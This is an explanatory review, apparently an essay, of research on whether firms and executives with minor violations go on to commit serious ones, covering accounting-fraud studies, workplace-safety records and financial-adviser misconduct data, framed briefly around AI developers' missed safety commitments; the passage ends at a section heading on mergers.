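# Does minor corporate misconduct predict serious violations? The evidence and its bearing on AI developers

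## What does it mean for a small violation to predict a serious one?

Researchers in finance, accounting, management and criminology have long asked whether companies and executives who break small rules go on to break important ones. The question matters most to outsiders such as investors, insurers and regulators, who can rarely see what pressure a firm's managers are under or how they justify cutting corners, but can often look up the firm's past fines and citations. *Profiling* (Kedia, Luo and Rajgopal, 2017) likens predicting violations from this record to the work of a credit bureau, which scores applicants on how they repaid earlier debts. Such prediction assumes, as the paper acknowledges, that the motives, opportunities and excuses behind old violations will also be behind new ones.

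AI developers are a current example. Some have missed safety commitments, such as publishing a report on a new model by a promised time. Outsiders want to know whether such lapses predict how these companies will act when keeping a safety promise requires a large sacrifice.

### Minor and serious

A minor violation is one that does little direct harm or carries a small penalty: a speeding conviction, a low-level safety citation, or a late safety report. A serious violation, such as accounting fraud or a fatal safety violation, does great harm or has grave legal consequences.

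Those definitions judge how serious a violation is by its harm and its penalty, which do not always agree. Many researchers judge by intent instead. *Executives' "Off-The-Job" Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk* (Davidson, Dey and Smith, 2012) separates accounting fraud, which insiders commit deliberately, from unintentional reporting errors. Both give investors false figures, and an error at a very large company can mislead them by more than fraud at a small one.

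The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces, uses different criteria for different classes of violation. Its "serious" label depends on the injury a hazard could cause, "willful" on the employer's state of mind, and "repeat" on the employer's record. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026), a review of 33 long-run studies of corporate offending, describes one sample of companies in which only 12% of OSHA violations fell outside the "serious" and "other" classes. A "serious" citation is therefore common, and it is a minor violation in the sense defined above if the hazard hurt nobody and the fine was modest. The "repeat" label marks a second breach as more severe than the first, so a firm can seem to be getting worse when it has only done the same thing twice.

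Most of this literature measures repeat offending. Kluin and colleagues found relatively little research on how serious corporate offences are or whether they grow more serious over time, since most studies look at one or two kinds of offence or lump all kinds together. A finding that past violations predict future ones may therefore mean only that firms with many small breaches go on to have more small breaches. Trivial and serious violations also don't always have the same causes. In a 1986 study of antitrust cases that the review covers, one measure of industry profitability was associated with more trivial violations but fewer serious ones, although other signs of squeezed profits had similar effects on both.

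### Prediction and cause

A car insurer can use past accidents to set prices without knowing why they predict future ones. A regulator who assigns inspectors to small violations in the hope of preventing disasters needs more than a correlation, because the plan works only if the small violations, or whatever else the inspectors change in stopping them, help cause the disasters. Researchers have to distinguish between three main explanations for why small violations predict serious ones.

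One explanation is a stable trait. Some people have less self-control or less regard for rules than others, and the same disposition can lead to a speeding conviction at thirty and falsified accounts at fifty. *Population Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Nagin and Paternoster, 2000) reviews this idea in research on ordinary crime. If this idea is right, the trait causes both offences, and the small one does not contribute to the large one. Davidson and colleagues call the executive version the propensity channel, in which an executive with a legal record is personally more inclined to break rules. Firms may have lasting traits too, such as a business model that is profitable only when someone ignores a regulation.

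Under escalation, by contrast, the first breach changes the offender's situation. Nagin and Paternoster describe crime as weakening the constraints on further crime and strengthening the incentives for it. For example, an executive who inflates one quarter's profit starts the next quarter with a gap to fill, and must either confess or inflate again.

The third explanation, a shared environment, matters more for companies than for lone offenders. Suppose a plant manager who fears being fired over a missed target skips a safety check in March, and a finance director under the same pressure books revenue prematurely in December. Neither act caused the other, and different people committed them. Kedia and colleagues stress the unspoken rule in some firms that getting the job done matters more than how it gets done. Davidson and colleagues use the term "culture channel" for cases where the chief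 executive creates such an environment, through lax controls or the choice of a finance director, and other people then offend.

These accounts imply different outcomes when a board replaces the chief executive. If the misconduct came from that person's character, the firm's risk falls and the next employer's rises. If it came from the environment, much depends on who created that environment. A successor can tighten controls that a predecessor neglected, but cannot end an industry-wide price war. Under the escalation account, a new chief executive helps mainly by stopping one violation from leading to another, for instance by admitting an old misstatement that the predecessor would have kept hiding.

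Now suppose the chief executive stays and a regulator prevents the first small breach but changes nothing else. If small breaches escalate into serious ones, a serious violation becomes less likely. If a bad character or a bad environment causes both, a serious violation remains just as likely, and outsiders lose their warning sign.

Criminologists have run tests of this kind on individuals. *Crime in Emerging Adulthood* (Piquero, Brame and colleagues, 2001) followed 524 serious young offenders in California for seven years after their release on parole, to see whether their offending changed when they married, found work or took drugs. The pure trait theory predicts that such events have no lasting effect once researchers allow for differences between people. The rival theory predicts that a job or a good marriage can lead an offender to stop, because crime had persisted partly by cutting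 that person off from both. Most research on individuals has found both stable differences between people and real effects of life events, according to *Temporal Linkages in Violent and Nonviolent Criminal Activity* (Brame, Bushway and colleagues, 2005).

Evidence of this sort is thinner for companies. Kluin and colleagues cite a 1997 study in which a change of chief executive was associated with less offending by the firm. A trait of the departed leader or a culture that leader created could explain this about equally well. Other changes could also explain it, since boards that remove a chief executive after a scandal often change much else in the same months. A problem in a firm's culture or structure is more likely when it breaks many unrelated rules than when it keeps breaking one kind, which may only mean that it lacks the expertise to comply.

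### Four ways to state the link

In a hypothetical example, researchers follow 1,000 firms for five years. At the start, 200 of the firms have a minor violation on record.

| | Serious violation | No serious violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor violation on record | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| No record | 20 | 780 | 800 |
| All firms | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The base rate is how common the serious violation is among all the firms, here 30 in 1,000, or 3%. The relative risk is the rate among firms with a minor record divided by the rate among firms without one, here 5% divided by 2.5%, or 2. Firms with a record were therefore twice as likely to commit a serious violation, but 190 of the 200 firms with a record committed no serious violation, and 20 of the 30 serious violators had no record.

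The odds ratio makes the same comparison using odds, which are the number of firms that had the outcome divided by the number that did not. The odds are 10 to 190 for firms with a record and 20 to 780 for the rest, so the odds ratio is about 2.05. The odds ratio nearly equals the relative risk when the outcome is rare, but the two differ more as the outcome becomes more common. With rates of 60% and 30%, for example, the relative risk would still be 2 but the odds ratio would be 3.5.

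Researchers often have to rely on the odds ratio, because frauds are rare and background checks are expensive. Davidson and colleagues compared 109 fraud firms with 109 similar firms not known to have committed fraud, a design known as a matched sample. Because the researchers set the share of fraud firms at half, they cannot use the sample to estimate the base rate. The design also distorts the relative risk. Suppose a sample combined all 30 serious violators from the table with 30 of the other 970 firms, chosen at random. About 6 of the randomly chosen firms would have a minor record. Then 10 of the 16 firms with a record would be serious violators, or 63%, when the true figure is 5%, and the relative risk would fall to about 1.4. The odds ratio would be 2, close to its value for all 1,000 firms. Davidson and colleagues therefore warn that their samples limit what anyone can infer about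 the size of the effect among US public companies in general.

A hazard ratio takes time into account by comparing two groups' hazards, the rates at which firms that have so far avoided a serious violation commit their first one. In the example, the hazard is roughly 1 per 100 firms each year for firms with a record and roughly 0.5 for the others, so the hazard ratio is about 2. The method suits corporate data because firms merge, go bankrupt or drop out of stock indexes partway through a study, and researchers can count each firm for only the years in which they could observe it.

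### The records and what they leave out

All such figures depend on what an agency, court or company recorded, and Kluin and colleagues note that official records substantially undercount corporate offending. Detection bias also distorts these records, because investigators are more likely to catch some violators than others.

Researchers usually identify accounting fraud from Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Releases (AAERs), the notices that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publishes about its accounting enforcement cases. The SEC began the series in 1982 so that readers could pick out the cases that involved accountants (Karpoff, Koester and colleagues, 2014, *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research*). Yust's *Measuring Accounting Fraud and Irregularities Using Public and Private Enforcement* notes that the SEC lacks the budget to pursue every fraud and often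 brings cases without alleging fraud. A sample drawn only from SEC cases would omit the "Repo 105" case, which concerned the accounts of the investment bank Lehman Brothers.

The main alternatives are restatements, in which a firm corrects accounts it has already published, and class actions, in which shareholders sue. Most restatements correct mistakes rather than fraud. Yust reports that many of the restatements that a widely used commercial database labels fraudulent involve no credible allegation of fraud, and that many real frauds never led to a restatement. Shareholders' lawyers have little reason to sue when the likely recovery would not cover their costs, and courts often dismiss the suits they do bring.

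*Proxies and Databases in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff, 2017) checked four popular databases (two of restatements, one of class actions and one of SEC releases) against detailed histories of 1,243 cases. Depending on the database, 13% to 61% of the events it should have contained were missing, and only 2.6% to 42.6% of the events it did contain were related to fraud. In one set of tests, covering matters such as profitability before and after the misconduct came to light, replacing one database with another reproduced the original result just 39% of the time.

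Missing cases are a particular problem for a matched sample because some of the firms classed as clean may have committed violations that nobody recorded. Random gaps mostly make a real difference between the groups harder to detect, but non-random gaps can produce an apparent difference where none exists. For example, earlier researchers concluded that the four biggest audit firms reduce fraud among their clients, but Yust notes that the SEC may just be less likely to investigate those clients.

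The dates in misconduct databases can also mislead. Karpoff found that the public first learned of the misconduct, on average, between 109 and 1,008 days before the database entry, and the misconduct began even earlier. A researcher who dates a fraud by its enforcement release could count an executive's speeding conviction as an early warning even though the fraud had already begun.

Records on individuals are most complete for US financial advisers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulator, publishes advisers' job histories, customer disputes and disciplinary events in a database called BrokerCheck. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) uses it to study about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. Because a disclosure does not always mean wrongdoing, the paper counts only six of FINRA's 23 disclosure categories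 as misconduct, including criminal offences, regulatory offences and disputes settled in the customer's favour. A narrower "severe" measure covers only clear dishonesty, such as fraud and unauthorised activity. Neither measure captures cheating that customers never notice.

Workplace-safety citations are far more plentiful, but they depend heavily on who inspects. The Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act* explains that federal law keeps OSHA out of working conditions that another federal agency regulates and lets states run their own programmes, so a national company's record may be scattered among several authorities with different practices. *The Determinants of Federal and State Enforcement of Workplace Safety Regulations* (Jung and Makowsky, 2013), which covers 1.6 million inspections between 1990 and 2010, reports that state inspectors found fewer violations as unemployment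 rose and that larger companies got more lenient treatment in several respects. Official "repeat" citations also understate how often companies break the same rule again. *The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections* tracked 91 commonly cited standards at manufacturing plants and found few formal repeats, but it found considerably higher rates of renewed violation for some standards when it matched later health inspections to health standards and later safety inspections to safety standards.

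Repeat inspections can also inflate the apparent link between early and later violations. Inspectors return after a serious finding to check whether the firm has fixed the problem, and Kluin and colleagues point out that the second visit may turn up more violations. Firm size also complicates comparisons. In one study they review, firms with more facilities had more violations in total but fewer per facility, so ranking firms by total violations would reverse the order given by violations per facility.

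Environmental data combine enforcement cases with companies' own reports of toxic releases, which are not always illegal. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the SEC keep separate records, and researchers find Justice Department records hard to obtain. To study violations across fields, Kedia and colleagues had to gather federal records by hand from eight agencies, covering product safety, competition, labour and the environment. Their sample included 4,621 firms between 1994 and 2011 and covered about 22% of the yearly company records in Compustat, a standard database of company accounts.

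## Do executives with personal legal records preside over more fraud?

If companies whose chief executives have speeding convictions commit more fraud, investors and boards can learn something about a company from its leader's private life, even though speeding has no direct bearing on the company's accounts. Davidson and colleagues tested this idea in a study they circulated in 2012 and published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2015. They expected a link through the propensity channel, citing Fisman and Miguel's 2007 finding that UN diplomats' unpaid parking tickets in New York were related to corruption in their home countries.

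### Matching fraud firms with clean ones

The researchers began with 852 firms that SEC enforcement releases had identified as having fraudulent accounts. Most were missing from the standard databases of share prices, company accounts or executive pay. That left 109 firms, whose frauds began between 1992 and 2004 and typically lasted about two years.

Davidson and colleagues paired each one with a firm in the same broad industry group that had nearly the same estimated risk of fraud, based on the chief executive's age and the firm's size, debt, growth prospects and share-price history. The pairing helps rule out other explanations for a link between personal legal records and fraud. For example, younger chief executives might both drive faster and run riskier companies.

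Licensed private investigators then searched federal, state and county databases for the chief executives' convictions, which ranged from speeding to domestic violence and drug felonies. The researchers counted only convictions up to the year before the fraud. They dated the start of each fraud from the SEC's account of the case rather than the date of the release, so they could be fairly sure the conviction came first.

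| Chief executive's record | Fraud firms | Matched firms |
|---|---|---|
| Serious conviction | 12 | 0 |
| Traffic convictions only | 10 | 5 |
| No conviction | 87 | 104 |
| Total | 109 | 109 |

About 20% of chief executives at fraud firms had a legal record, compared with 4.6% at the matched firms, according to *Don't Sweat the Swanky Stuff*, strategy+business' summary of the published article.

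### How large is the difference?

Among chief executives with a record, 22 ran fraud firms and 5 ran matched firms. Among those without a record, 87 ran fraud firms and 104 ran matched firms. These counts give an odds ratio of about 5.3. The working paper's main estimate looks much smaller, at a hazard ratio of 2.2, which means that in any given year a fraud was about 120% more likely to begin under a chief executive with a record than under one without.

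The two figures differ mainly because the odds ratio counts each firm once, as either a fraud firm or a clean one, while the hazard model has a separate entry for each year. For a fraud firm, those entries cover the chief executive's tenure through the year the fraud began, and the matched firm's entries cover the same years. If a chief executive with a speeding conviction runs a company honestly for eight years and starts a fraud in the ninth, the company adds eight clean years and one fraud year to the data.

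Chief executives with records account for 206 of the 1,703 yearly entries and 22 of the frauds, or about 10.7 frauds per 100 entries. The others account for 1,497 entries and 87 frauds, or about 5.8 per 100. By this rough calculation, the fraud rate is only 1.8 times as high for executives with records. The full model, which also adjusts for each firm's past performance and for how common fraud was in its industry, gives a ratio of 2.2.

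Because half the firms in the sample committed fraud, many of the clean years under chief executives with records come from firms that later committed fraud, which pulls the hazard ratio towards 1. Among ordinary companies, nearly all clean years belong to firms that never commit fraud, so the true ratio could be closer to the odds ratio of 5.3. But that odds ratio depends on just five convicted chief executives at the matched firms. If the investigators had found two more, it would have been 3.7. A conventional 95% confidence interval, ignoring the matching, runs from about 1.9 to 14.5.

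The estimate is much larger for frauds in which the SEC accused the chief executive personally. For these, the working paper gives a hazard ratio of 7.5. The gap suggests that frauds under convicted chief executives were more often committed by the chief executives themselves, since the two hazard ratios should be similar if a record were equally associated with every kind of fraud.

### Chief executives and finance directors at the same firms

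Fraud firms may differ from clean ones in ways the matching missed, so Davidson and colleagues looked only at the chief executives and finance directors of 75 randomly chosen fraud firms. Both executives at a firm work under the same board, in the same industry and with the same auditors. If the one with a criminal record is more likely to take part in the fraud, the firm's circumstances cannot easily explain it.

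The SEC named 48 of the 75 chief executives and 37 of the 75 finance directors as perpetrators. The paper's percentages imply that the SEC named about 15 of the 18 chief executives with a record (83%) and 33 of the 57 without one (58%), and about 8 of the 13 finance directors with a record (62%) and 29 of the 62 without one (47%). After adjusting for press coverage of each executive and ownership of luxury goods, the researchers estimate that the SEC was 42% more likely to name an executive with a record. The figure fell to 25% when they excluded firms where the SEC named neither executive.

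This is the study's best evidence that the record reflects something about the individual, but it does not fully control for the firm. The regression pools all 150 executives, so some of the result may come from comparing people at different firms. A strict comparison within firms can use only those where the SEC named one executive and not the other, and by the paper's counts there were 25. The SEC also decides whom to name, and it may find it easier to build a case against one participant than another.

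Some of the working paper's numbers are also inconsistent. Its counts imply that the SEC named neither executive at 20 of the firms, but the text gives 14. The hazard ratio of 7.5 is also hard to reconcile with the counts. The SEC named about 33 chief executives without records in this subsample alone, so even if it had named all 22 with records in the full sample, the unadjusted ratio of the yearly rates could not have exceeded about 4.8. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

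### Could something else explain the link?

The fraud sample contains only frauds that the SEC found and pursued. Fraud firms averaged 355 press articles a year, compared with 184 for the matched firms, and publicity may attract investigators. When Davidson and colleagues adjusted for press coverage, the hazard ratio for fraud fell only slightly, to 2.0.

They also tested an outcome that does not depend on the SEC. Companies under pressure to please investors sometimes adjust their accounts just enough to reach the profit that analysts have forecast. The share of quarters in which a company hit the forecast exactly or beat it by one cent was about 5.6 percentage points higher when its chief executive had a record. Good planning can also produce such results, so they do not prove manipulation, but the difference makes it less likely that the main result comes only from the SEC's choice of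 whom to investigate.

A taste for risk is another possible explanation. People who enjoy risk might both drive too fast and take chances with the accounts, without any special contempt for the law. The researchers used motorcycle ownership and the firm's investment behaviour as signs of risk-seeking, and the size of the chief executive's signature as a sign of narcissism. None of these measures was significantly correlated with having a record, and the link with fraud remained after adjusting for them. However, the measures are crude, and the signature data covered only 70 firms.

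Boards also choose whom to hire, and executives choose where to work. A company that tolerates questionable conduct may be more willing to appoint someone with a conviction. Davidson and colleagues found no sign of this in their matched sample, but could not find a suitable statistical method to rule it out for legal records.

### What a record did not predict

Davidson and colleagues found no reliable evidence that other managers committed more fraud, or that accountants made more honest mistakes, under chief executives with records. Both would be expected if these executives made their companies generally laxer. The estimated hazard of the SEC naming other insiders was lower under a chief executive with a record (hazard ratio 0.56), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

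About 8% of chief executives had a record at the 94 firms that had restated their accounts because of honest mistakes, compared with 7% at 179 firms that had not. The risk of fraud or error also did not rise the longer a chief executive with a record stayed in charge, as it might if the company's controls were slowly weakening.

These results count against the culture channel but do not rule it out. Only about eight chief executives at the error firms had records. The hazard ratio for errors was between 1.2 and 1.8, depending on the adjustments, and a study this small cannot distinguish an 80% increase from no increase. The stronger evidence against the channel is that a record was associated with fraud by the chief executive but not with fraud by colleagues.

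Luxury spending had nearly the opposite pattern. The researchers counted cars that cost more than $75,000, boats longer than 25 feet and homes worth more than twice the typical local price as luxuries. Chief executives who owned any of these were no more likely to commit fraud themselves, once the researchers adjusted for other factors. But other insiders at their firms were more likely to commit fraud, and the firms made more accounting errors. The hazard of an error was 41% lower under chief executives who owned no such luxuries, and the hazard of fraud by other insiders was 94% lower. The second effect is so large that it probably depends on a handful of cases.

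The risk of fraud also rose by about 6% a year during the tenure of luxury owners and fell by about 6% a year during the tenure of the others. Luxury owners were more likely to appoint finance directors with similar tastes, and over their tenure they became more likely to have social ties to the outside directors who were meant to supervise them. Luxury purchases are legal, so these findings are not about minor violations, but in this sample such purchases were a better guide to a company's controls than a criminal record was.

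### Other signs of an executive's character

Some executives have left signs of dishonesty in their companies' files. A stock option gives its holder the right to buy shares at a set price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. An executive who secretly backdates the grant to a day when the shares were cheaper gains at the shareholders' expense. Biggerstaff, Cicero and Puckett (2015), in *Suspect CEOs, Unethical Culture, and Corporate Misbehavior*, searched data from 1992 to 2009 for chief executives whose option dates were repeatedly and suspiciously favourable. They identified 249, about five times as many as chance would produce, so roughly 50 of them may have just been lucky.

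Fraud occurred at 8.82% of these executives' firms and at 2.94% of firms of similar size in the same industries. The suspect executives' firms also narrowly met or beat analysts' forecasts more often and bought more companies. To check whether the executives had brought these practices with them, Biggerstaff and colleagues compared firms before and after a new chief executive arrived. Acquisitions and signs of managed earnings increased after a suspect executive took over, mainly when the new executive came from outside the company.

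Davidson and colleagues' study lacks the before-and-after test, although that test covers managed earnings and acquisitions, not fraud itself. Backdating is also financial misconduct at work, often secret and for personal gain, so its link with accounting fraud is much less surprising than a link between speeding tickets and fraud. A company that fails to notice false option dates may have weak controls that let other misconduct through.

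Cline, Walkling and Yore (2018), in *The consequences of managerial indiscretions*, collected press reports that accused executives of dishonesty, substance abuse, violence or sexual misconduct outside the company's business. The sample contains 219 indiscretions, including the 2012 allegation that Yahoo's chief executive had lied about having a computer science degree. Walkling (2017), in a piece with the same title, writes that the companies involved were significantly more likely to manipulate earnings, and to face shareholder lawsuits or federal fraud charges over unrelated conduct. Their shares lost an average of 1.6% of their value when the news came out, or 4.1% if the accused was the chief executive.

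These were allegations, and some may have been false. The order of events is also less clear than in the study of convictions. In an earlier draft, *The Agency Costs of Managerial Indiscretions*, Cline, Walkling and Yore (2013) measured earnings manipulation in the same year that the indiscretion became public. They acknowledge that trouble at work could cause the private misconduct, for instance if an executive under stress drinks more. They knew of only one such case in their sample, an airline chief executive arrested for drink-driving after a merger had failed.

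Weak boards are a more serious complication. The same draft scores each board on four signs of poor supervision, such as being unusually large or having directors with too many other board seats. Each additional sign went with a 9.3% higher chance of an indiscretion. A weak board might therefore tolerate badly behaved executives and also fail to stop accounting abuses. Publicity could also contribute, since a newspaper scandal may lead lawyers and regulators to examine a company they would otherwise have ignored.

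A data leak let researchers identify misbehaving executives without relying on the press or the police. In 2015 hackers released the records of Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking extramarital affairs, exposing users whether or not anyone had suspected them. The data covered 36 million accounts, including a million paying users in the United States, according to UT News' *Marital Infidelity and Professional Misconduct Linked, Study Shows*.

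*Do Personal Ethics Influence Corporate Ethics?* (Griffin, Kruger and Maturana, 2016) found that firms whose chief executives and finance directors used a marital infidelity website were more than twice as likely to engage in two forms of corporate misconduct. Differences between regions, firms and executives did not explain the link, and neither did use of the site by other executives. The published version, *Personal Infidelity and Professional Conduct in 4 Settings* (2019), reports that financial advisers who had engaged in professional misconduct and white-collar defendants in SEC cases were also twice as likely to use the site.

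Using the hacked data removes one source of detection bias but leaves another, because the researchers still had to rely on official records to identify professional misconduct. Comparing known offenders with other people also does not establish which behaviour came first, since an adviser might have joined the site years after cheating a client. Still, a similar link appeared in different professions, which makes it harder to attribute the result to one regulator's practices.

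### How minor were the convictions?

The traffic offences in Davidson and colleagues' sample are much closer to what people mean by a minor violation than backdating, which is more serious, or an affair, which usually isn't a violation. It therefore matters how much of their result depends on the traffic offences.

The headline figures seem to overstate the link between chief executives' legal records and fraud. Fraud firms had 17 more chief executives with records than matched firms did. Serious convictions, which included drink-driving, drug felonies and domestic violence, account for 12 of the 17, and no chief executive at a matched firm had one. Excluding those 12 people leaves 10 chief executives with traffic convictions at fraud firms and 5 at matched firms. The odds ratio then drops to about 2.4, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.8 to 7.3. Traffic convictions may well predict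 fraud, but these counts are too small to show it.

Davidson and colleagues report in a footnote that their results hold when they replace the general measure of a record with the presence or absence of speeding tickets. This gives some support to the idea that minor violations matter, but the footnote gives no estimate of the effect and does not mention excluding people who had both a speeding ticket and a serious conviction. If several of the 12 serious offenders also had speeding tickets, their frauds would make speeding look more informative than it is.

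A later study separates the two groups more clearly. Davidson, Dey and Smith (2019), in *Executives’ Legal Records and the Deterrent Effect of Corporate Governance*, examined executives' trades in their own companies' shares. Such trades are often legal, but not when they are based on important information that the public lacks. Because executives must report their trades, researchers can measure the profits without waiting for the SEC to bring a case, and can compare executives at the same firm.

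Executives with records earned significantly more than colleagues without them from both buying and selling shares, and their profits increased with the severity of the offence. High profits do not prove that anyone broke the law, but Davidson and colleagues also looked at blackout periods, when companies forbid insiders to trade, often because results are about to come out. Blackout policies reduced the profits of executives who had only traffic offences but had no apparent effect on the profits of those with serious offences, who were also more likely to trade during blackouts and to report their trades to the SEC late.

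## Do people with a misconduct record offend again, and does misconduct spread to colleagues?

Davidson and colleagues had only 27 chief executives with legal records to study. FINRA's records on US financial advisers are extensive enough for researchers to measure fairly precisely how often offenders reoffend. They also include job histories, so researchers can test whether advisers become more likely to offend when they work alongside colleagues with misconduct records.

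### How often do advisers offend again?

In the 2019 version of their study, Egan and colleagues report that 7% of advisers have a misconduct record and that roughly a third of these are repeat offenders. The 2017 version puts the share of repeat offenders at 27% among those who were still registered. If disclosures fell on advisers at random, only about 2% of offenders would receive another, because about 0.6% of advisers receive a misconduct disclosure in any given year and the data follow offenders for an average of 3.6 years after their first one.

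Medical malpractice looks much more like bad luck than adviser misconduct does. Their yearly rates are similar, at roughly 1%, but malpractice eventually involves more than half of US doctors, while adviser misconduct stays within a small group.

Most of the misconduct in the study falls between trivial lapses and outright fraud. The study's definition includes job losses after allegations of wrongdoing, offences, and settled customer disputes, but excludes complaints that customers withdrew or lost. About a quarter of the disputes concern unsuitable investments and a third concern false or missing information. About 7% of the allegations are of fraud. The median settlement is $40,000.

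Egan and colleagues compared advisers who worked for the same firm, in the same county and in the same year. Those with a misconduct record were 2.4 percentage points more likely to receive a new misconduct disclosure that year. Adding this to the average rate of 0.6% gives 3%, or five times the average. Because that average includes advisers with a record, they were roughly six to seven times as likely to offend as advisers without one. Still, about 97 in 100 advisers with a record had no new disclosure in a given year.

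Comparing advisers within firms matters because misconduct records are much more common at some firms than at others. Almost one adviser in five had a record at one large firm, but only about one in 36 did at another. If two advisers share an employer and a local clientele, a lax employer or unusually quarrelsome clients cannot explain the difference between them. The kind of work they do might still explain it, since an adviser who never meets clients has little chance to mislead them. With measures of productivity and quality added for advisers still working, the gap fell to 1.4 percentage points, still more than twice the average yearly rate.

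The risk is highest soon after an offence. About 11% of offenders received another disclosure one year later, compared with 4% after five years and 1.5% after nine. One scheme with many victims could inflate the early figures by producing disclosures in successive years, but this is less likely to explain why the rate is still elevated after nine years. The decline does not prove that offenders reform, because some of the worst may have left the industry by then.

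These figures mostly concern repetition, not escalation from small offences to large ones. Repeat offenders were 8 to 19 percentage points more likely to commit a particular type of offence if they had committed it before. Disputes that customers withdrew or lost, which the study considered too weak to count as misconduct, also predicted later misconduct to some extent. This is the closest finding to a link between minor and serious violations. Past misconduct was still highly predictive under the study's narrower measure of severe misconduct, but that does not show whether people who commit small offences later commit large ones.

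### How rehiring keeps offenders in the industry

Reoffending on this scale is possible only because most offenders keep working as advisers. In the year after a misconduct disclosure, 52% stay at their firm, 21% move to another and 27% leave the industry, compared with about 9% of all advisers who leave it in a normal year. Individual firms are fairly strict, since 48% of offenders leave their firm in that year, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of the offenders who leave find another job in the industry within a year, not much below the 52% of leavers without recent misconduct.

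The new jobs are usually worse. Compared with colleagues who left the same firm at the same time, offenders went to firms that paid almost $15,000 a year less, employed about 25% fewer advisers and had more employees with misconduct records. Firms with more misconduct hired more offenders and were less likely to dismiss advisers who offended again, a pattern that Egan and colleagues call "matching on misconduct".

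Keeping an offender can make financial sense for a firm. Advisers who offended last year are about 10 percentage points more likely than others to offend this year, and the average settlement is $550,000, so dismissing one saves the firm roughly $55,000 in expected costs. But the offenders firms kept brought in about $52,000 a year more in revenue than those who lost their jobs. This calculation is crude and leaves out any harm to customers that the firm does not pay for.

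Misconduct records are public, so customers could avoid these advisers, but Egan and colleagues suggest that many do not know that the records exist or how to read them. Misconduct is more common at firms that serve ordinary households, and in counties with more older people and fewer college graduates. These patterns hold both for cases started by customers and for those started by firms or regulators, so they do not simply reflect some customers complaining more.

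### Criminal records from before the job

New advisers have no professional record for employers to check, so Law and Mills (2019), in *Financial Gatekeepers and Investor Protection*, studied criminal records from before people became advisers. They had reason to doubt that these records would predict professional conduct. FINRA has allowed some applicants with such records to register on the grounds that their offences were "youthful indiscretions", and it regards teenage drink-driving or drug possession as having no direct bearing on how someone behaves professionally.

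Criminologists have found that between 39% and 78% of white-collar criminals, depending on the sample, had been in trouble with the law before. But an employer needs to know what share of people with a record go on to commit white-collar crime, and that share could be tiny even if many white-collar criminals have a record.

Advisers with earlier criminal records were more than 30% more likely to have customer complaints and to engage in misconduct, according to Law's summary of the study. The complaints against them were also more likely to end in an award or settlement, including settlements above $100,000. Their clients did not seem to get anything in return for the extra risk, since mutual funds run by the firms that employed such advisers did not perform better or charge less.

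The 30% increase is much smaller than the fivefold difference for advisers with a professional misconduct record. The two studies use different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an offence committed on the job predicts later misconduct much better than one committed years earlier outside it. Screening may also have weakened the link that Law and Mills found, because FINRA and employers had presumably already turned away some of the most worrying applicants.

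### What happens when a complaint disappears?

Advisers can ask arbitrators to delete a complaint from the public record, a process called expungement. *Deleting misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) identified 6,660 such requests from 2007 to 2016. For customer complaints, the rules allow deletion only if the claim was false, clearly mistaken or impossible, or if the adviser was not involved. Arbitrators nonetheless approved 84% of the requests they decided on the merits.

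Advisers with a deleted complaint and no other misconduct on record were 2.3 percentage points more likely to face a new allegation in a given year than others with a clean record. If the deleted complaints had all been baseless, the two groups should have behaved about equally well. The average rate was 0.7%, and the paper concludes that these advisers were 3.3 times as likely to offend as the average adviser. This seems to be an arithmetic slip, since 2.3 plus 0.7 is 3.0, which is about 4.3 times 0.7. Among advisers at the same firm, in the same county and year, the 2.3-point gap falls to 1.8 points.

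This result could occur even if arbitrators decide carefully, because some true complaints lack proof and some guilty advisers will be cleared. An adviser who has faced a weak complaint is still more likely to have done something wrong than one who has faced none. Customers may be quicker to complain about an adviser whose record looks bad, but they cannot see a deleted complaint, so their suspicion is unlikely to explain why advisers with deleted complaints receive new ones.

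Honigsberg and Jacob also tested whether deleting a complaint causes more misconduct. Advisers who win deletion probably had better cases than those who lose, so the researchers relied on the random step in how FINRA chooses arbitrators. For each case, a computer draws a random list of candidates from the area, and each side strikes off the names it dislikes. Some arbitrators in the data had approved every request and others had refused every one. An adviser whose list happens to include many lenient arbitrators is therefore more likely to win, for reasons unrelated to the adviser's conduct. When the list's approval rate was 10 percentage points higher, the chance of winning rose by 9 to 14 points.

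One of the paper's main estimates, which relies only on this element of luck, is that advisers who won a borderline case went on to face new allegations in 0.31 more years, on average, than those who lost. Winners may take more risks because they expect to escape again, or because FINRA, which punishes repeat offenders more heavily, will treat their next offence as a first. They also stay in the industry longer and so have more time to offend, but further tests suggest that this is not the main reason.

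Winning by luck should not have changed the advisers' behaviour if offending depended only on fixed character. But much of the increase comes from further deleted complaints, which the study counts as new misconduct. Some advisers may have learned that they could get complaints deleted and sought deletions more often, without treating their customers any worse.

### Why do colleagues offend alike?

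Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage with a reputation for fraud, was eventually expelled from the industry. Many of its advisers moved to other firms, and soon afterwards some of their new colleagues began committing similar frauds. In *Is Fraud Contagious?*, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018) tested whether advisers pick up misconduct from their colleagues. FINRA already treats this as a possibility and places extra requirements on firms that employ many people from disciplined firms.

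The obvious explanation for such cases is that colleagues influence each other. An adviser might learn how to commit misconduct from a colleague, notice that the colleague was never punished, or come to think that everybody does it.

Selection (who joins a firm and who leaves) can produce the same pattern without anyone's behavior changing. Dishonest advisers may look for employers who tolerate them, and the hiring that Egan and colleagues describe brings offenders together at the same firms. A firm's share of offenders can also rise over time partly because advisers with clean records leave. Gelman and Shoham, in *Misconduct and Market Implications of Honest Advisers' Decisions*, studied the industry from 2004 to 2019. In an average year, nearly 17% of advisers left their firm. After a large rise in misconduct at the firm (one standard deviation), the chance of leaving rose by about 2.5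 percentage points more for advisers with clean records than for those with a disciplinary history. Those who left tended to join firms with less misconduct.

A shared setting could also explain misconduct among colleagues. If the manager of an office never checks trades, several advisers there may start cheating independently.

### The evidence from mergers

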